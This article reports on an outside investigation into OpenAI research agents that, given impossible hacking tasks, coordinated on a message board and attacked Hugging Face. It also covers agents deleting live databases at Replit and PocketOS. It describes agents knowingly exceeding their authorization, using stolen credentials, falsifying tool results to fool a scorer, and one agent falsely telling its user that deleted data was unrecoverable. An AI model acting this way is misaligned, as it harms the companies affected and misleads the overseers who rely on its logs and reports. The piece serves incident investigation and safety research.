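Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, spent six days at OpenAI and spoke with nine of its researchers in some depth. OpenAI did not pay them, but it gave them GPT-5.6 Sol usage worth about $400,000, by their estimate, for the analysis.

They had planned a single visit of two days, and their findings changed a good deal as OpenAI gave them more data.

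| Visit | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July 30–31 | About 80 transcripts, later about 285; the full message board arrived late on the last day | No confident conclusions |
| August 5–6 | The same 285 transcripts and the full message board | A clearer picture of the agents' reasoning, but most of the attack was missing from the transcripts |
| August 15–16 | About 1,300 transcripts | Nearly every message traceable to its author; discovery of falsified tool results |

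OpenAI had chosen the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later estimated that they covered only about 30% of the agents' activity in the attack. For the last visit, it supplied every transcript that mentioned the message board.

To check whether this larger set was complete, the researchers drew 100 messages at random and had an AI agent search for the author of each. It found the exact action that wrote the message in 93 cases and a likely author in 6 more. The researchers conclude that the agents in their transcripts produced well over 95% of the board's activity. A sample of 100 is a little small for that claim, since 99 successes are also compatible with a true share of about 95%. Still, few studies of agent behaviour test for missing records.

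The transcripts did not record when each action took place. The researchers estimated the times from moments when an agent saw a clock, then tested the method by hiding known times and predicting them. The median error over about 139,000 predictions was 12 seconds, and 99.8% were within five minutes. Where an agent rarely saw a clock, an estimate could be hours off, so the order of closely spaced events is sometimes uncertain.

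### What happened, and what the agents wrote about it

The order of the main events is the best-supported finding because several independent records support it. The message board had its own timestamps, the transcripts contained the actions behind the messages, and Hugging Face and OpenAI had each reconstructed the technical steps of the attack.

To study the agents' motives, the researchers relied on what the agents wrote as they worked. GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour and labelled every reason they gave for joining.

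| Stated reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer, the program that grades the tasks, or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find solutions or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| Carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Reset the target program | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, yet they went on working for days. A log of their actions alone would not explain this, but their reasoning and messages do. They had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. In fact, OpenAI had no such check in place, and as the researchers understand it, an agent could have got a perfect score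 by submitting the flag it already had.

This is unusually good evidence for a stated reason. The agents wrote it down before and during the work, repeated it to one another, and spent days on projects that would have been pointless without it. But it explains the group's behaviour better than any one member's. The labels total 367, or nearly four stated reasons per agent, and counting them can't show which ones an agent would have needed in order to join. The researchers also had no time to check the labels carefully.

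The agents' reasoning also shows that many of them knew they were exceeding their task. The researchers checked 10 to 30 transcripts and found that agents often said so, and that none had concluded the attack was part of the job. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another called the attack out of scope but continued, reasoning that the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. The sample is enough to show that such awareness was common, but it is too small to give a reliable percentage for all 700 attackers.

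In their reasoning, agents called the attack out of scope, which corrected an earlier impression that the models may not have considered what they were doing to be cheating. Fortune (2026) had suggested this in July, before any outsider had read the reasoning. Hugging Face's forensic analysis had found roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Investigators could reconstruct the agents' movements from those records, but they had no access to the reasoning.

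Ethical doubts rarely changed what the agents did. One agent declined to take part. Another kept using stolen credentials but chose not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access, and dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would be social engineering. A search of all the transcripts found that between three and six agents had considered alerting a human, but none had tried to.

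### Why parts of the account remain uncertain

About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI deactivated and encrypted after the incident. GPT-5.6 Sol powered the rest. The researchers could not run the internal model, so they could not test what caused the attacks by giving it a solvable task, or removing the message board, and seeing whether it still attacked.

The researchers also had to rely on AI analysts that they considered unreliable. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol searched them and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The researchers then picked passages from this analysis to check by hand. One analyst overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. When an agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face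 under a harmless-sounding description, the analyst's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. The researchers found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was analyzing, which may have made their overall picture too charitable. Sol had itself taken part in the attack. The researchers saw no sign that it lied to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed.

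On the last visit, the researchers found that at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained tool results that an agent had falsified, so these transcripts did not match what the computer had done. All the falsified results they found were small tests and easy to recognise. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the automated search missed some cases that the researchers knew of, and they could not rule out subtler falsification. Whenever agents explained the purpose, it was to fool the automated scorer rather than people. In a separate search, the researchers found no agent planning to falsify its chain of thought.

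A tool-call log is more trustworthy than an agent's work report only if the agent can't interfere with the harness that writes the log. The operator can check the log against a second record that the agent can't reach, such as the database provider's own log. In July, Hugging Face's records served as that second record.

The terms of access limited what readers can check. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report and allowed only thirty direct quotations from the chain of thought, so the report paraphrases much of the reasoning. Wijk and colleagues say that, apart from removals they point out, nothing important to their conclusions is missing. They also acknowledge that some of their judgement calls were affected by not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’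 behavior* praised the researchers but objected to OpenAI's terms, and wanted the kind of access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates accidents.

### How OpenAI explains the behaviour

The researchers' agreement with OpenAI did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI's own report addresses the first question and touches on the second.

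According to OpenAI, training had sometimes rewarded similar conduct. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program it could not see. It reached the hidden original, copied it and received the reward. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a specific timestamp, which its interface did not allow. It took over administrator rights to do so and was also rewarded. When OpenAI searched the chains of thought from one of the training runs behind the research model, it found that such out-of-bounds probing became more common as training went on. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed about as frequent overall, but more serious forms, such as passing data to one another, rose sharply.

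These rewards plausibly contributed to the attack, since this type of training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. But the model was also becoming more capable, and a more capable model may find more ways around an obstacle even without being rewarded for it. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would have to train a comparable model without rewarding the shortcuts. The outside researchers did not check any of these findings because they did not see OpenAI's report before it came out.

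OpenAI also compared tasks. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898, or 22%, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved:

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

This supports the view that agents looked for a way around their tasks because the tasks were impossible. Part of the gap may exist because an agent that cannot solve its task runs longer and has more time to come across the board. OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to take part.

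In a preliminary experiment after the incident, OpenAI gave agents ExploitGym tasks with the harness and system prompt that Codex customers use. The agents' tendency to break into out-of-scope systems fell to less than 1% of its level under the plainer research prompts. This is the closest either report comes to a causal test. The harness and the prompt changed together, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered.

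The two reports differ on what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues think information about the scorer was the more important motive. The AI analyst judged that the main reason was information about the scorer for about 60% of the agents and solutions for about 30%. The agents' actions fit both accounts. For example, a private file of earlier test runs could have contained both solutions and clues about the scorer. Most of the 100 agents mentioned both aims.

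OpenAI and the outside researchers also differ on the falsified records. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors finally see, but the researchers found false results in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. Both statements could be true if the monitors use a different log from the one the researchers received. Until OpenAI explains the difference, its assurance is a weak reason to trust an agent's transcript after a security breach.

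Some of the events behind the incident had happened before. According to OpenAI, agents had been leaving one another notes on the same server since May, during training tasks unrelated to ExploitGym. OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that required a rare combination of events, and the combination may well have been rare even though some of its parts were not new.

### When an agent deletes a company's data

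Few victims of an agent's mistake have investigators with access to the agent's raw reasoning and $400,000 of computing. An ordinary firm usually has only the session transcript, the logs of the service that held the data, and whatever the agent writes when asked what happened.

In the best-known early case, from July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, during which the agent was supposed to change nothing. It deleted the live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives and a similar number of companies. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent wrote that it had panicked on seeing empty query results. It also told him that the data could not be restored, but the restore function worked when he tried it.

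In April 2026, Jer Crane reported a similar loss at his company PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms. An agent in the code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at PocketOS's hosting provider. The volume contained the live database, and deleting it also deleted the backups. The agent wrote afterwards that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment and had not checked.

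| | Replit, 2025 | PocketOS, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the records can establish | The agent deleted the live database during a freeze | The agent deleted the volume with a token from an unrelated file |
| The agent's account of its motive | It panicked | It guessed that only test data was at risk |
| What that account predicts | Nothing definite | It would have stopped if it had known that the volume held live data |

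Both confessions came after the deletions, but the PocketOS agent's explanation is more useful because an operator could check it by running the same task in a copy of the system where the volume is labeled as holding live data. The Replit agent said it "panicked", which describes how a person might feel but doesn't help an operator decide what to change. Its one checkable statement, that the data was gone for good, was false, and Lemkin would have lost the database if he had believed it.

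In both cases the records were enough to suggest a remedy. A firm can deny an agent permission to delete live data, or store its backups elsewhere, without knowing why the agent acted as it did. Knowing why matters more for predicting what the agent will do where there are no such safeguards.

The Hugging Face researchers had better evidence of motive than either firm because they could read what the agents wrote before acting. This evidence does not prove motive, because OpenAI had trained the research model to persist at long tasks and to collaborate with other agents, and either tendency could have led an agent to the message board without appearing in its reasoning.

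### Why a case can't give a rate

An incident proves that something can happen, and a good investigation shows how. At OpenAI, agents given impossible tasks searched for shortcuts, which led to a shared server, a message board and then an attack on another company. Operators can test for or block each of these steps in their own systems, for example by checking whether agents on separate jobs can write to the same place.

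OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, but the exact number is not public. If there were 40,000, the 700 attackers were just under 2% of them. Among the 533 agents that had already spent some hours on the board, over 90% joined the attack. Neither percentage measures how often an agent would do this by itself, because the agents were reading one another's messages and following one another's lead. Statistically, the 700 decisions are closer to one event than to 700 independent ones. Most coding work also does not involve an impossible hacking task or hundreds of other agents offering to help with it.

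The researchers read the transcripts that mentioned the message board. This was the right choice for reconstructing the attack, but it would have excluded any agent that faced an impossible task and simply reported failure. The transcripts can therefore show what the participants had in common, but not whether those features distinguished them from the agents that behaved well.

Collecting more cases helps only in part. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which agents from leading developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by escaping a sandbox or inventing results. The Decoder concludes that the Hugging Face attack was not an isolated case. The 44 incidents show that such conduct occurs at more than one company, but calculating a rate would also require the number of runs without such conduct. Incidents with similar outcomes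 may also have different causes.

### What METR wants investigators to have

METR has proposed that AI companies keep systematic records of such incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. Investigators would try to establish, among other things, which safeguards were active, whether the agents deceived people, and whether they would have gone further in other conditions. They would also look into whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedy would remove the cause.

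These questions call for more access than the researchers had at OpenAI:

| What METR asks for | What Wijk and colleagues had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour | No access to the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments in which the agents ran | About 1,300 transcripts, with most of the relevant activity |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
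| Automated searches of the training data | None, as training was out of scope |
| Experiments that leave out parts of the training data (METR calls these helpful for deeper work) | None |

The first item would do most to fill the gaps in the July investigation. With access to the research model, investigators could have given it an impossible task many times, with and without a message board, and counted how often it left its sandbox. They would then have had a rate, which a single incident can't provide, and a way to test the agents' stated motives. OpenAI had a sound security reason to lock the model away, so investigators would probably have to work with it on OpenAI's premises, behind stronger barriers than those it had already broken through.

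METR accepts that an investigation of this scope could take weeks or months, and suggests starting with shorter ones to establish the basic facts. The July investigation was closer to the short kind, but the researchers still needed three visits, and four times as many transcripts as they had after the first, to learn that some of the records were false.
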